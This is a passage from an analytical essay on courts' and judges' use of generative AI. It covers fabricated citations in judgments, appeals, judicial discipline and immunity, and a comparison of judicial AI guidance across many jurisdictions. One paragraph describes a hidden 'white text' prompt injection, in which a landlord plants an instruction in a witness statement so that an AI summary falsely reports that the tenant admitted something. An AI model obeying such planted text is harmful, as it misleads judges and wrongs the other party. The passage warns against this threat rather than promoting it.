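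She called AI the most plausible explanation for *Lubbe* but made no such finding, because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to respond. She also refused to ask him privately, since the parties could not have scrutinised his answer.

Opperman then decided the section 18(3) application afresh, using real authorities, and made the same order as the acting judge. She found that the father had engineered the crisis. He had stopped paying and let the children's enrolment lapse while his application to reduce his maintenance payments was stalled, apparently because he had not fully disclosed his finances. Nothing suggested that he couldn't afford the unpaid fees of R277,078. The business-class flights for one five-day trip to Europe had cost R623,237. The son was in his last year of primary school, so he would have had to change schools twice in two years, and the public school would have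 taught both children in Afrikaans, a language they had never been taught in.

Wright and Opperman disagreed about the law on a point unrelated to the invented case. Wright thought circumstances can be exceptional because they matter a great deal to the children, even if they are common. Opperman read a Supreme Court of Appeal decision as requiring something out of the ordinary, and she found it in the father's conduct.

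Wright's approach is the quickest for the family, but it leaves the father's serious complaint unanswered. Opperman's took longer to write but gave him a decision based on real law, which the acting judge had not. Neither approach rewarded him for exposing the errors, and the court ordered him to pay the mother's costs, including those of two counsel. A future litigant with a weak case and a suspicious judgment may decide that checking the citations isn't worth the money. In both courts so far, either a party's lawyers checked them or nobody did. An appeal court could encourage checking by sparing the losing party the cost of proving the errors.

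### The Indian rule that such a decision is no decision

Four weeks earlier, on 2 July 2026, the Supreme Court of India took a much stricter approach in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). A bank had lent money to one company in a group, and a second company, Essel Infraprojects, had guaranteed the loans. When the borrower defaulted, the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against the guarantor. The tribunal did so in August 2024. A suspended director appealed, arguing among other things that a corporate restructuring had moved the guarantor's liabilities to another company. The appellate tribunal rejected the appeal in September 2025.

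The Supreme Court checked six authorities on which the first tribunal had relied. Three did not exist. Two had correct citations, but the paragraphs quoted from them were invented. The sixth had a wrong citation and an invented paragraph. The bank swore that its lawyers had cited none of them and that they came from the first tribunal's own research. The appellate tribunal had repeated all six names in its decision without noticing the errors.

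The two Supreme Court judges declared that a decision relying on fabricated authority is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the outcome. They said courts must set a decision aside "even if an iota of fake or hallucinated material" enters the decision-making. They compared invented precedents to a release of methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. They cancelled both tribunals' decisions, expressed no view on who should win, and told the first tribunal to decide the application again, preferably within two weeks.

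The result may well have been right. According to the appellate tribunal, clause 8 said the guarantee would survive the guarantor's merger with another company. That reason comes from the contract and doesn't depend on any of the six authorities. A court that asked whether the errors had made a difference might have decided the case on clause 8 alone.

### Arguments for and against the strict rule

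The best argument for the Indian rule is that nobody can reliably say what a judge would have decided without the invented cases. An appeal court that declares them harmless has to guess, and it will be tempted to find that the judge would have reached any result it agrees with anyway. A judge who never opened the authorities may not have read the evidence closely either. The strict rule avoids this guesswork and gives courts a strong reason to check every citation before issuing a judgment, because a single failure wastes the whole case.

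AI errors in a judgment can also damage confidence in the court. A landlord who loses because the judge relied on a case that doesn't exist will find it hard to believe that the court considered his argument, even if a higher court later rules that the result was correct.

But the parties bear the consequences, even though they did not choose the authorities. In the deposit claim, the tenant has won £1,050 under the correct rule. If the invented citation makes the judgment void, the tenant has to wait for another hearing and perhaps lose another day's pay to attend it. The tenant could also lose that hearing, because the landlord now knows why he lost and can look for the carpet invoice he failed to bring the first time.

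In Johannesburg, the harm would have been immediate. Without an enforceable order, the father could have argued that his duty to keep the children at the school was suspended until the Supreme Court of Appeal dealt with his case. By then, the school year would have been over or nearly over.

The strict rule is also harder to apply than it looks, because a court has to tell "fake or hallucinated" material from an ordinary slip. Opperman's own judgment contains a slip, since her table correctly dates a case called *Incubeta* to 2014 but a footnote gives the year as 2024. Nobody would cancel her judgment for that. Yet a wrong reference for a real case is the most common error in the acting judge's list, and one of the six faults the Indian court relied on was a wrong citation combined with an invented paragraph. A losing party with enough money could search any long judgment for such a mistake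 and call it a hallucination.

Calling a decision a nullity also does not undo its effects. The Mumbai tribunal had appointed an insolvency professional and frozen claims against the company almost two years earlier. The Supreme Court had to order the parties to keep things as they stood on 2 July until the tribunal decided again, which would seem unnecessary if there had never been a decision.

A better test is whether the appeal court can do the trial judge's work itself. Opperman could, because she had all the parties' evidence in writing. The guarantee and loan account in the Indian case were also documents, so the court there could probably have decided the case itself or sent it back only to the appellate tribunal. If the outcome depended on which witness the trial judge believed, an appeal court that never saw the witnesses cannot make that judgment, and a new hearing is the only honest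 remedy.

In June 2025, a judge in Esquel, in Argentina's Chubut province, convicted a man of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The written judgment still contained a chatbot's note that a section was re-edited and ready to copy and paste. In October, the local criminal appeal court annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge. The man may be guilty, but a judge must weigh the evidence before sending him to prison, and the appeal judges could not tell how much of the reasoning was the trial judge's own.

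### An arbitral award and a judgment in Quebec

In arbitration, the parties choose and pay a private judge, called an arbitrator. In Quebec, they cannot appeal the arbitrator's award, and a court may cancel it only on a short list of grounds, which does not include mistakes of law.

These limits shaped the Quebec Superior Court's decision in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (22 April 2026). A care home claimed about $1.2 million from a public health body for places it had kept available from 2019 to 2022. Their agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days. The health body gave its final refusal in November 2021, and the home's association gave notice in August 2024, about two and a half years too late. In August 2025, the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the notice was late. He supported his view of the law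 with an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. None of the five existed, and the reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases.

The home and its association first argued that the 90-day limit was unlawful. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument for two reasons. Even if the arbitrator had misread the law, that would not be grounds for cancelling the award, and the province's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice period in a building contract in 2012.

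Their second argument succeeded. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision, so an arbitrator who delegates it breaks the agreed procedure. The health body objected that nobody had called an expert to prove that the arbitrator used AI. Sheehan replied that a civil court requires proof only on the balance of probabilities. Since every authority the arbitrator relied on was fictitious, Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his power and given up control of the result. Sheehan cancelled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

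Practical Law, a legal information service, describes the ruling in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award* (2026) as the first in Canada on the use of AI by a decision-maker rather than by a party. The ruling's weakest step is inferring from the invented authorities that the arbitrator delegated his decision to AI. He may have decided that the claim was late, which was fairly obvious from the dates, and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. That would be careless research, but he would still have made the decision himself.

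Sheehan answers by stressing the value of writing, and quotes the Court of Appeal's observation that people with a judicial function often discover that a decision is wrong only when they try to give reasons for it. On this view, an arbitrator who leaves the reasons to a machine has skipped part of deciding. This is persuasive for a difficult point of law, but it is less clear what the arbitrator would have discovered by writing the reasons in a case about a notice that was about two and a half years late.

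Unlike the Indian court, Sheehan did not make cancellation automatic. He said a court should weigh the seriousness of the breach, the damage to the integrity of the process, and the effect on the award. Minimal use of AI, or an error on a minor point, might not justify cancellation. He added that an appeal court, which can examine the merits, might uphold a correct decision despite the breach. His decision differed from the one in Johannesburg mainly because Opperman could reconsider the case on real law, whereas Sheehan could only leave the award standing or cancel it.

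In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported on a commercial fraud case in which the Quebec Superior Court had ordered payment of more than $120 million. The defendants appealed, alleging that the judgment cites Supreme Court of Canada decisions that do not exist. Nobody has confirmed that AI was involved, according to *Where’s the source for this?* in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine. The report added urgency to the guidelines that Quebec's courts issued in September, which bar judges from blaming errors on the tool (CFJC Today, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*, 2026).

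If the allegation is right, the appeal will test Sheehan's approach in a case involving a very large sum. A fraud finding of that size presumably rests on extensive evidence about who did what, and setting it aside over a few citations would throw all of that away. To uphold the finding, the Court of Appeal would have to show that real authorities support the same result.

### Disciplining the judge

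Disciplining a judge, unlike setting the judgment aside, penalizes the judge and doesn't make the parties start again.

Opperman held that the discrepancies were enough to call for an answer to a charge of professional misconduct, and sent her judgment to the chairperson of the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers. She stressed that she was passing on observations, not findings. The country's judges normally answer to the Judicial Conduct Committee, but the system has a gap for acting judges, because the constitutional procedure for removing a judge applies only to permanent ones. The easy way to deal with an acting judge who performs badly is to avoid reappointing them, but that imposes no sanction, leaves nothing on the public record and lets them go back to advising clients. The council keeps its power over practising lawyers while they serve as acting judges and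 afterwards.

The misconduct in question is failing to check, so the council does not have to find out where the *Lubbe* citation came from. A judge who cites a case in five paragraphs without opening it has been careless, whether the name came from a chatbot, a clerk or old notes. Opperman considered this worse in a judge than in a lawyer, because a lawyer's opponent would ordinarily expose an invented case, but a judge writing a judgment has no opponent to do so.

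Judges can reasonably worry about being disciplined for their decisions, because a government could use discipline to punish rulings it dislikes. Requiring judges to open the cases they cite carries little of that risk, because the requirement applies however they rule and a librarian can check whether they complied.

Courts have so far acted more quickly against lawyers than against judges, and have fined lawyers and referred them to regulators since 2023. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Supreme Court of India called it misconduct for an advocate to cite unverified AI precedents and told the Bar Council to work out penalties. It called the same conduct in a judge a "serious lapse" and ordered no inquiry into the tribunal members, although the evidence before it indicated that the advocates were not to blame. Judges Neals and Wingate answered to a senator, who may have political reasons for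 criticising one ruling and ignoring another. A disciplinary body that hears from the judge and publishes its findings would be fairer to everybody.

### Suing the judge

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in a Nevada divorce case, tried to hold Judge Mari Parlade accountable after she denied five of his motions together as frivolous. She denied them because they lacked the heading "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES", which the local rules required. Phillips said he had included those words, but not in capital letters. According to Yona, in *No Can Sue*, he took this as proof that AI had read the motions and that the judge had checked nothing.

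He sued her in federal court, claiming that she had delegated the whole decision to AI. On 12 August 2026, Judge Gloria Navarro permanently dismissed the lawsuit. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman, 2026) quotes the main passages of the ruling. Judicial immunity protects American judges from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even if they acted wrongly, maliciously or beyond their authority. It does not cover non-judicial acts or acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction.

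Phillips argued that a ruling without human thought could not be a judicial act. Navarro looked at the kind of act instead and concluded that immunity applied however Parlade had reached the ruling, because issuing rulings is a normal function of a judge and this one concerned a case before her.

The ruling did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, and Berman found no fact in it suggesting that she had. The evidence Phillips relied on is thin. A search that misses a phrase because of its capital letters is typical of old-fashioned keyword software, and language models usually handle such differences easily. A person applying the rule very strictly could also have rejected the motions.

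The case illustrates why judges have immunity. Almost every trial has a loser, and some losers will believe that the judge was corrupt, biased or, now, let AI decide the case. If they could all sue, judges would spend their time defending themselves and might favour whichever party seemed more likely to sue. If immunity did not cover decisions delegated to AI, litigants could easily allege delegation, and judges would find it very hard to disprove because they would have to give evidence about how they reached the decision.

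Immunity leaves other remedies in place. The losing party can appeal, or ask a higher court for a writ, an order that directs the judge to do something or stop doing it. The judge can also face a disciplinary complaint, or prosecution if they have committed a crime. JURIST's *US federal judge rules Wisconsin judge cannot claim immunity* reports that a federal court refused to dismiss charges against Hannah Dugan, a Wisconsin judge accused of obstructing immigration officers. Relying on a chatbot would not normally be a crime.

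None of these remedies repays the parties' wasted money. If a county court judge cites a case that AI invented and the landlord spends £2,000 on a successful appeal, a costs order would usually make the tenant pay, though the tenant did nothing wrong either. A legislature could keep judicial immunity and have the state refund the cost of correcting errors when the court itself introduced the fabricated authorities.

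Navarro's ruling also does not contradict Opperman's view that a decision by a machine would deny a party a hearing before a court, because immunity determines whether the judge must pay damages, not whether the litigant received a proper hearing under section 34. A ruling written entirely by AI could count as a judicial act in a lawsuit against the judge and still be overturned on appeal.

### Whether any judge has handed the decision to AI

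Opperman looked for reported cases in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and the United States in which a judge had expressly delegated legal reasoning or the outcome to generative AI, and found none.

| Decision | Evidence that AI was used | Who used it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neals's ruling, June 2025 | The judge admitted it | An intern | The judge withdrew it |
| Wingate's order, July 2025 | The judge admitted it | A law clerk | The judge replaced it |
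| Argentine conviction, June 2025 | The judgment contained a chatbot's reply | The judge | The appeal court annulled it |
| Quebec award, August 2025 | A court inferred it from five invented authorities | The arbitrator | The court set it aside |
| Indian insolvency order, August 2024 | The Supreme Court treated invented passages as AI-generated | Apparently the tribunal | The Supreme Court set it aside |
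| South African ruling, March 2026 | No finding | Unknown | The appeal court confirmed the order |
| Quebec fraud judgment, reported March 2026 | Allegation only | Unknown | The defendants appealed |
| Nevada family court ruling | Allegation only | Unknown | A federal court dismissed the lawsuit |

The statement is still correct as she worded it. Subordinates of the American judges Neals and Wingate used AI, but neither judge said he had let a tool choose the result. The strongest counterexample is the Quebec award, because a Canadian court had found, three months before Opperman's judgment, that AI had taken over a decision, but the decision-maker was an arbitrator, not a judge. The Argentine judge comes closest to her description, but Argentina was not among her four countries, and a leftover line about copying and pasting is stronger evidence of who wrote a passage than of who decided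 the man was guilty.

Opperman's search was also fairly limited. She doesn't mention Neals, Wingate or the Quebec award, and the footnote to her statement about American sanctions refers back to a web page of the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia.

Even a perfect search would have shown little, because a judge who delegates a decision has good reason not to say so "expressly". *The right to a human judge*, by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, argues that such a right is almost impossible to enforce for this reason. Judicial deliberations are confidential, judges need not reveal what their clerks contributed, and South African courts presume that judges keep their oath unless there is cogent evidence that they haven't. In *FJL v TGO*, the errors were tabulated, confirmed and undisputed, but they proved only that the acting judge had not checked his sources. Webber Wentzel also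 points out that Opperman's remark on section 34 is not binding, since the result did not depend on it.

Two US federal judges, who could answer anonymously, reported using AI for "making decisions". This is only a little evidence, but if either meant it literally, at least one judge has already used AI this way in the United States, where Opperman found no reported case of it.

Fabricated authorities are a poor way to detect that a judge has let AI decide a case, because they expose only careless users of tools that invent cases. They will become less useful as retrieval and automatic citation checks improve. A judge who accepts a complete draft without reading the file will then sign a judgment in which every case exists and is described accurately. Neither the father's lawyers nor the librarian would have found anything wrong with such a judgment. A saved prompt asking who should win,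 timestamped before the judge's first note, would be much better evidence than any number of nonexistent cases.

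## What judicial bodies permit and forbid

To prevent faulty judgments rather than correct them later, many court systems and judicial councils have issued judicial guidance, meaning rules or advice for their own judges and staff. Nearly all of it starts from the principle that a human judge decides the case, but the rules that follow can be very different. China's Supreme People's Court adopted this principle in December 2022 and ruled out decisions by AI however far the technology advanced. Eighteen months later, Shenzhen's courts began using a language model to generate draft judgments. Quebec's courts adopted the same principle in August 2026 and advised judges not to let AI write any part of their analysis.

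### England and Wales

Current guidance advises judges in England and Wales on their own use of AI, and a position statement of 9 October 2026 sets conditions for the senior judges and officials who choose, test and introduce AI tools. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) dates the guidance to 31 October 2025, about six months after the version it replaced.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance lists summarising long texts, preparing presentations, writing emails and memoranda, and transcribing meetings as potentially useful tasks for AI. It does not recommend using AI for legal research to find new information that a judge cannot verify, although judges may use it as a reminder of material they would recognise as correct. It also does not recommend AI for legal analysis, because current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning".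 Drafting the reasons for a judgment is on neither list. The closest the guidance comes to addressing it is a general remark that generative AI could be a "potentially useful secondary tool" if judges follow the rest of the advice.

The objection to using chatbots for legal analysis is based on the quality of public chatbots in October 2025, so it will lapse as they improve. Some judges may think it already has, given GPT-5's perfect score in the car accident experiment. If judges were instead required to do the analysis because the parties are entitled to a judge's analysis, the rule would apply however good the software became.

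The guidance is firmer about confidentiality. Judges should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the whole world, and report an accidental leak of personal data as a data incident. The guidance also warns about "white text", which is hidden in a document so that software reads it but people don't. In the deposit claim, the landlord could add a line in white letters to his witness statement, instructing any AI tool to report that the tenant had admitted staining the carpet. A judge who read only the summary would be fooled, because she wouldn't see that the statement contains no such admission.

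The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes its approach as "cautious but positive". Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued it shortly before he was due to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice. According to Scottish Legal News, the statement prohibits AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it.

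Whether a judge may use AI to draft a judgment depends largely on the meaning of "displacing". If the judge in the deposit claim has decided on £1,050 and settled the grounds before asking Copilot to write them up, she can fairly say that the tool displaced nothing. That claim is much harder to make if she asks for a complete draft before forming a view. On this reading, the English position allows AI to draft reasons for an outcome the judge has chosen but forbids it to propose the outcome. Judges currently have to infer this, so a sentence on drafting in the next version of the guidance would help them.

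According to Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, the statement also limits judges to approved tools, which must store data in the UK, protect it to the standard of business software and have web access switched off. The lack of web access protects confidential files but makes the tools worse at research. In Drozdov and colleagues' test, no model answered more than 9% of legal questions fully correctly without search tools. An approved tool would therefore need its own legal database before judges could sensibly use it to find the law.

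Before the statement, the judiciary ran pilots on summarising, transcription, redaction, plain-language writing, chronologies and document analysis, and measured how much human checking the outputs needed. A steering group chaired by the lead AI judge must now assess the legal, ethical and security issues before any new tool or use goes ahead. This review matters for judicial independence because the government supplies the software. In the Ministry of Justice's *Courts* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Sarah Sackman said that the judiciary is constitutionally independent and sets its own AI policies. She also said that judges had received Copilot just as the ministry's civil servants had.

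### Quebec

Quebec's four levels of court (the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Québec and the municipal courts) were much stricter. Their chief judges signed joint guidelines on 31 August 2026 and announced them on 4 September in *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec, 2026). They said that generative AI cannot do the work of judging, "même en partie" (even in part).

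The guidelines themselves, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, advise against using AI for:

- substantive legal reasoning
- analysing facts, or assessing evidence and credibility
- determining the outcome
- drafting any part of the analysis, justification or orders in a decision
- looking for outside information that could affect the decision and that the parties have had no chance to debate

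A judge may consider using AI for administrative tasks, and to arrange facts the judge has already identified into a chronology, write a strictly descriptive summary, or find information in a specific document given to the tool rather than through an open web search. A judge may also use it to correct, rephrase or translate text the judge has written.

The Quebec guidelines let judges use AI to edit text, but not draft judgments, and a separate section says judges should not give draft judgments to an AI tool. Press reports suggested a broader permission. CFJC Today, for example, described it as covering text that judges have already written. A Quebec judge who asked Copilot to look for inconsistencies in a judgment before handing it down, as Birss does, would be departing from the guidelines.

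Under the rules on summaries, a tool may report what someone said or wrote, and in what order, so that the judge can check it against the source. Only the judge may decide what is relevant, decisive or credible. In the deposit claim, a tool could list the tenant's statements about the carpet in date order, but it could not pick out the three that matter.

The chief judges are cautious partly because the courts have no secure, authorised AI tool and the workings of commercial ones are largely opaque. They also hold, as a matter of principle, that judging is an exclusively human act. A secure tool would meet much of the practical concern, and the guidelines provide for revision if one becomes available, so judges might then be able to use it to proofread draft judgments. The ban on using AI to draft reasons would probably remain, because it rests mainly on the principle.

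One of the four courts, the Superior Court of Québec, had just tested secure tools. In its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), 22 volunteer judges used nine specialised assistants for 98 days from December 2025. The assistants could edit and translate text, check citations and search particular statutes, but not draft judgments or interpret the law. The judges ran 893 sessions, more than half with the writing assistant. On 90 invented test questions, the writing and translation tools scored 9.3 to 9.8 out of 10 and the legal research tools scored 7.8 to 9.0. The citation checker produced one hallucination.

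Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 89% wanted to keep the tools, and none reported that AI had influenced a judicial decision. These results are mildly reassuring at best, because people are bad at noticing this kind of influence and volunteers are more likely to be enthusiastic about the tools. Halfway through, a Microsoft update changed how the assistants behaved, and the team had to test everything again. That finding is more useful to other courts, because a court that approves a tool once and never retests it may end up relying on a version it never approved.

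### Whether the Quebec rules are workable

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make law easier to use, agrees with the substance of Quebec's guidelines but calls them a "list of prohibitions and risks". In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), he argues that they leave judges either to avoid AI whenever they are unsure or to conclude that they cannot use it at all. He thinks a summary that makes no judgment about what matters wastes the technology's main strength, which is pointing out inconsistencies. He also asks what a judge could put into the tool if notes, confidential information and unchecked documents from the parties are all prohibited.

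The guidelines do describe five kinds of permitted use, but Shniger is right that these permissions are worth little in practice. According to the guidelines' own self-assessment form, very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories. Descriptive selection is also hard to separate from normative selection, because leaving an email about the carpet's age out of a summary is a decision about relevance, whoever makes it. A chronology of every document would avoid this problem, but it would not save the judge much reading.

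The strongest part of the Quebec text is in that form, where judges can note whether they did their own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using its output as a starting point for their reasons, and kept a record of their earlier thinking. These practical steps against anchoring would be just as useful in a court that allowed far more drafting, so it is odd that the guidelines make the form optional.

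In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, the Canadian lawyer Lee (2026) defends the restrictions as a protection for the rule of law. Canada's Charter guarantees anyone charged with an offence a hearing before an independent tribunal, and she argues that a system whose reasoning even its designers cannot follow should have no part in that hearing. Her argument is persuasive against a tool that proposes a verdict, but it gives less reason to forbid a secure tool from correcting the grammar of a finished judgment.

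Elsewhere in Canada, courts rely mainly on the guidelines of the Canadian Judicial Council (2024), under which judges should never delegate their decision-making authority. The council suspected that some judges were already using generative AI without realising it. In Canadian Lawyer's 2026 survey, *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, eleven courts said the council's guidelines shaped their judges' approach, but only three had rules for law clerks. This gap is serious because an intern and a law clerk introduced the errors in the American rulings by Neals and Wingate.

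### The EU's AI Act

The EU regulates AI systems as well as the people who use them. Annex III of the AI Act lists as high-risk those systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar tools for alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

Courts may use high-risk systems only with safeguards. The developer must manage the risks, document the system, build in logging and design it so that people can oversee it. The court must assign competent people to oversee the system and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The court must also tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. According to the Act's preamble, the final decision must remain a human activity.

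A listed system is exempt from these duties if its task is so limited that it poses no significant risk. It might perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption. The preamble also excludes purely administrative tools, such as those that anonymise judgments.

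Of the levels of delegation, the Act probably treats drafting reasons as high-risk, but not administrative help or editing. Research is harder to classify because the list names it, yet a tool that only retrieves past cases might count as preparatory. General chatbots are also hard to classify, because the category depends on a system's intended purpose and ChatGPT was not designed for judges. A court that adopted a general model for high-risk work could take on the developer's responsibilities.

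None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period that may give systems already on the market by then more time.

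### Italy, Brazil and India

Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October of that year, reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and making orders. The Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI to organise court services and simplify judges' work. Until the EU rules apply in full, it also authorises the AI tools that ordinary courts may test and use. The article gives a government ministry the power that in England belongs to a group chaired by a judge. It does not settle whether a judge who has made all the reserved decisions may let an AI tool write them up.

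In March 2025, Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees every court except the Supreme Federal Court, adopted Resolution 615. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, an Australian comparison of rules as they stood in 2025, summarises the resolution as letting AI support judges, who remain responsible for the final decision. The resolution classes AI-generated text that helps a judge write a decision as low-risk if the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version. Tools that assess evidence, or reach conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts, are high-risk and need regular audits. The council bans some uses, including scoring people's personalities to predict whether they will reoffend.

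Brazilian judges can choose whether to mention in a decision that they used AI to draft it, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audit. This is a good compromise because it spares the parties notices about trivial uses, such as correcting punctuation, and keeps a record in case someone later needs to know how the judge produced the text.

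In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala in India issued a policy that forbids the district courts it supervises from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. Judges and staff may use approved tools for other work, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission notes that courts must keep an audit of every use and of how a person verified the result. India's Supreme Court published draft rules for all courts and asked for comments in June 2026. Under the draft, a judge could not base a judgment solely on information from AI, according to the newspaper Gujarat Samachar. This limit is weak, because a judge who spent two minutes on the file before signing an AI draft would not have relied solely on AI.

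### Australia and Ireland

The Supreme Court of New South Wales issued some of the strictest guidelines for judges in November 2024. Under the guidelines, judges should not use generative AI to formulate reasons for judgment or to analyse evidence in preparation for giving those reasons. They also should not submit any part of a draft judgment to it, even for proofreading. They may use it for secondary legal research if they understand its limits.

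The Supreme Court of Victoria told litigants in 2024 that it did not use AI to make decisions or prepare reasons, because AI does not engage in a reasoning process. This reason is close to Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument that a machine's output rests on correlation and not on a rationale, and it would exclude even a highly accurate model. *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the court issued new guidelines for judges in May 2026, together with a practice note warning lawyers that they may be sanctioned for citing unverified AI output.

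Ireland published its first guidelines in late 2025, borrowing heavily from the English ones. Irish Legal News' *Irish judges told they can use AI for some tasks* reports that judges may use AI to summarise information, write speeches and do administrative work, but should not use it for legal research or analysis. Unlike many other texts, the 11-page document also requires judicial assistants and other support staff to tell their judge when they have used generative AI. The English guidance only tells judges to discuss AI use with their staff. The Irish rule is better because a judge who doesn't know that a memo came from a chatbot has no reason to check that each case exists.

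### The Council of Europe and UNESCO

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, both advise many court systems. In 2018 the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted an ethical charter with five principles. Its appendix ranks uses of AI from those to encourage to those to consider only with "extreme reservations".

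In its newer guidelines, which cover generative AI, the Council of Europe's commission stresses effective human control, transparency and traceability, and includes the state's liability for damage the technology causes. Most guidance for judges does not mention litigants who have to pay for an appeal because a judge cited an invented case, but state liability could help them.

UNESCO consulted in 2024 on draft guidelines with 13 principles and published the final version in December 2025. Under the draft, courts should consult the people affected before they adopt an AI system and should publish key information about it without being asked. Neither organisation can compel judges, so their influence depends on national courts copying their guidance, as Colombia's judicial council did with the UNESCO draft. The Colombian guidelines require judges to disclose whether, how and with which tools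 they used AI in a decision.

### The United States

On 31 July 2025, the month in which Neals and Wingate withdrew their faulty rulings, the Administrative Office of the US Courts sent the federal courts brief interim guidance on AI. Its director, Robert Conrad, described the guidance that October to Senator Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. The guidance allows courts to use and test AI tools but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. Judges and staff should independently verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose its use. Each court may set its own policy. Grassley called for binding rules instead.

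A separate proposed rule of evidence would hold machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert witnesses when a party offers it without an expert. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in November 2026 that officials were close to shelving the rule after disputes about the burden on lawyers and even the definition of AI. The rule would not change what a judge may draft with AI, and shelving it would leave the interim guidance as it is.

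State courts have gone further, though their rules differ. California requires any court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy covering its staff and judges' administrative work. For judges' work in deciding cases, a "standard" recommends similar precautions but does not require them. Delaware bars judges and staff from delegating their decision-making function to AI. South Carolina bars them from drafting orders and opinions with generative AI "without direct human oversight and approval", which in effect permits its use by anyone who reviews the draft.

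### Where the texts agree and differ

The table lists the main texts that govern particular judges or court systems. It omits the Council of Europe and UNESCO texts, which offer principles for others to adopt.

| Body | Date | Binding force | Research | Drafting reasons | Deciding | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judiciary of England and Wales | October 2025; October 2026 | Guidance, with approved tools only | Not recommended, except as a reminder | Not on either list of tasks; AI may not displace the judge's reasoning | No | No general duty |
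| Quebec's four levels of court | August 2026 | Recommendations | Only within a document the judge supplies | No | No | No duty |
| European Union | 2024; applies to courts from December 2027 | Law | Yes, usually with high-risk safeguards | Yes, with high-risk safeguards | A human makes the final decision | Courts must inform individuals |
| Italy | October 2025 | Law | Ministry authorises tools | No express rule | No | No express rule |
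| Brazil's National Council of Justice | March 2025 | Binding on nearly all courts | Yes, if the judge checks it | Yes, on the judge's instructions | No | Judge's choice, but the court keeps a record |
| High Court of Kerala | July 2025 | Binding on district courts | Approved tools, if the judge checks the results | No | No | Internal audit of every use |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales | November 2024 | Guidelines | Yes, with care | No | No | Staff tell the judge |
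| Irish judicial committee | Late 2025 | Guidelines | No | No AI for legal analysis | Judge remains responsible | Staff tell the judge |
| US federal judiciary | July 2025 | Interim guidance | Yes, if the user checks it | Left to each court | Advises against it | Users should consider it |

Every court here expects a human to decide the case and answer for the result. South Africa's judges want the same but do not yet have a policy. In July 2026 their conference resolved that a steering committee should finalise a draft that sets clear rules on permitted and prohibited uses and keeps human decision-making at the centre. The draft was still unfinished in October because of concerns about governance and data security, according to *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026). Meanwhile, one South African judge had used ChatGPT to reconcile car payments.

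The texts disagree about research partly because some are older than others. The English and Irish texts were written with public chatbots in mind, not products that search a legal database. A better rule would, like Quebec's, depend on where the answer comes from, but it would permit an official database of cases and statutes as well as a single document.

What judicial bodies permit does not strictly follow the levels of delegation. New South Wales lets judges use AI for some research but forbids them to have it proofread a judgment, even though proofreading delegates far less of the judge's work. The ban is probably meant to protect confidentiality. A leaked draft would reveal who is going to win, and in a large commercial case someone could trade shares on that information. This is a good reason to keep drafts out of public chatbots, but a weak reason to keep them out of a secure system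 that already holds the court's files. Rules would be easier to follow if they dealt separately with which information may leave the court's systems and which work the judge must do personally.

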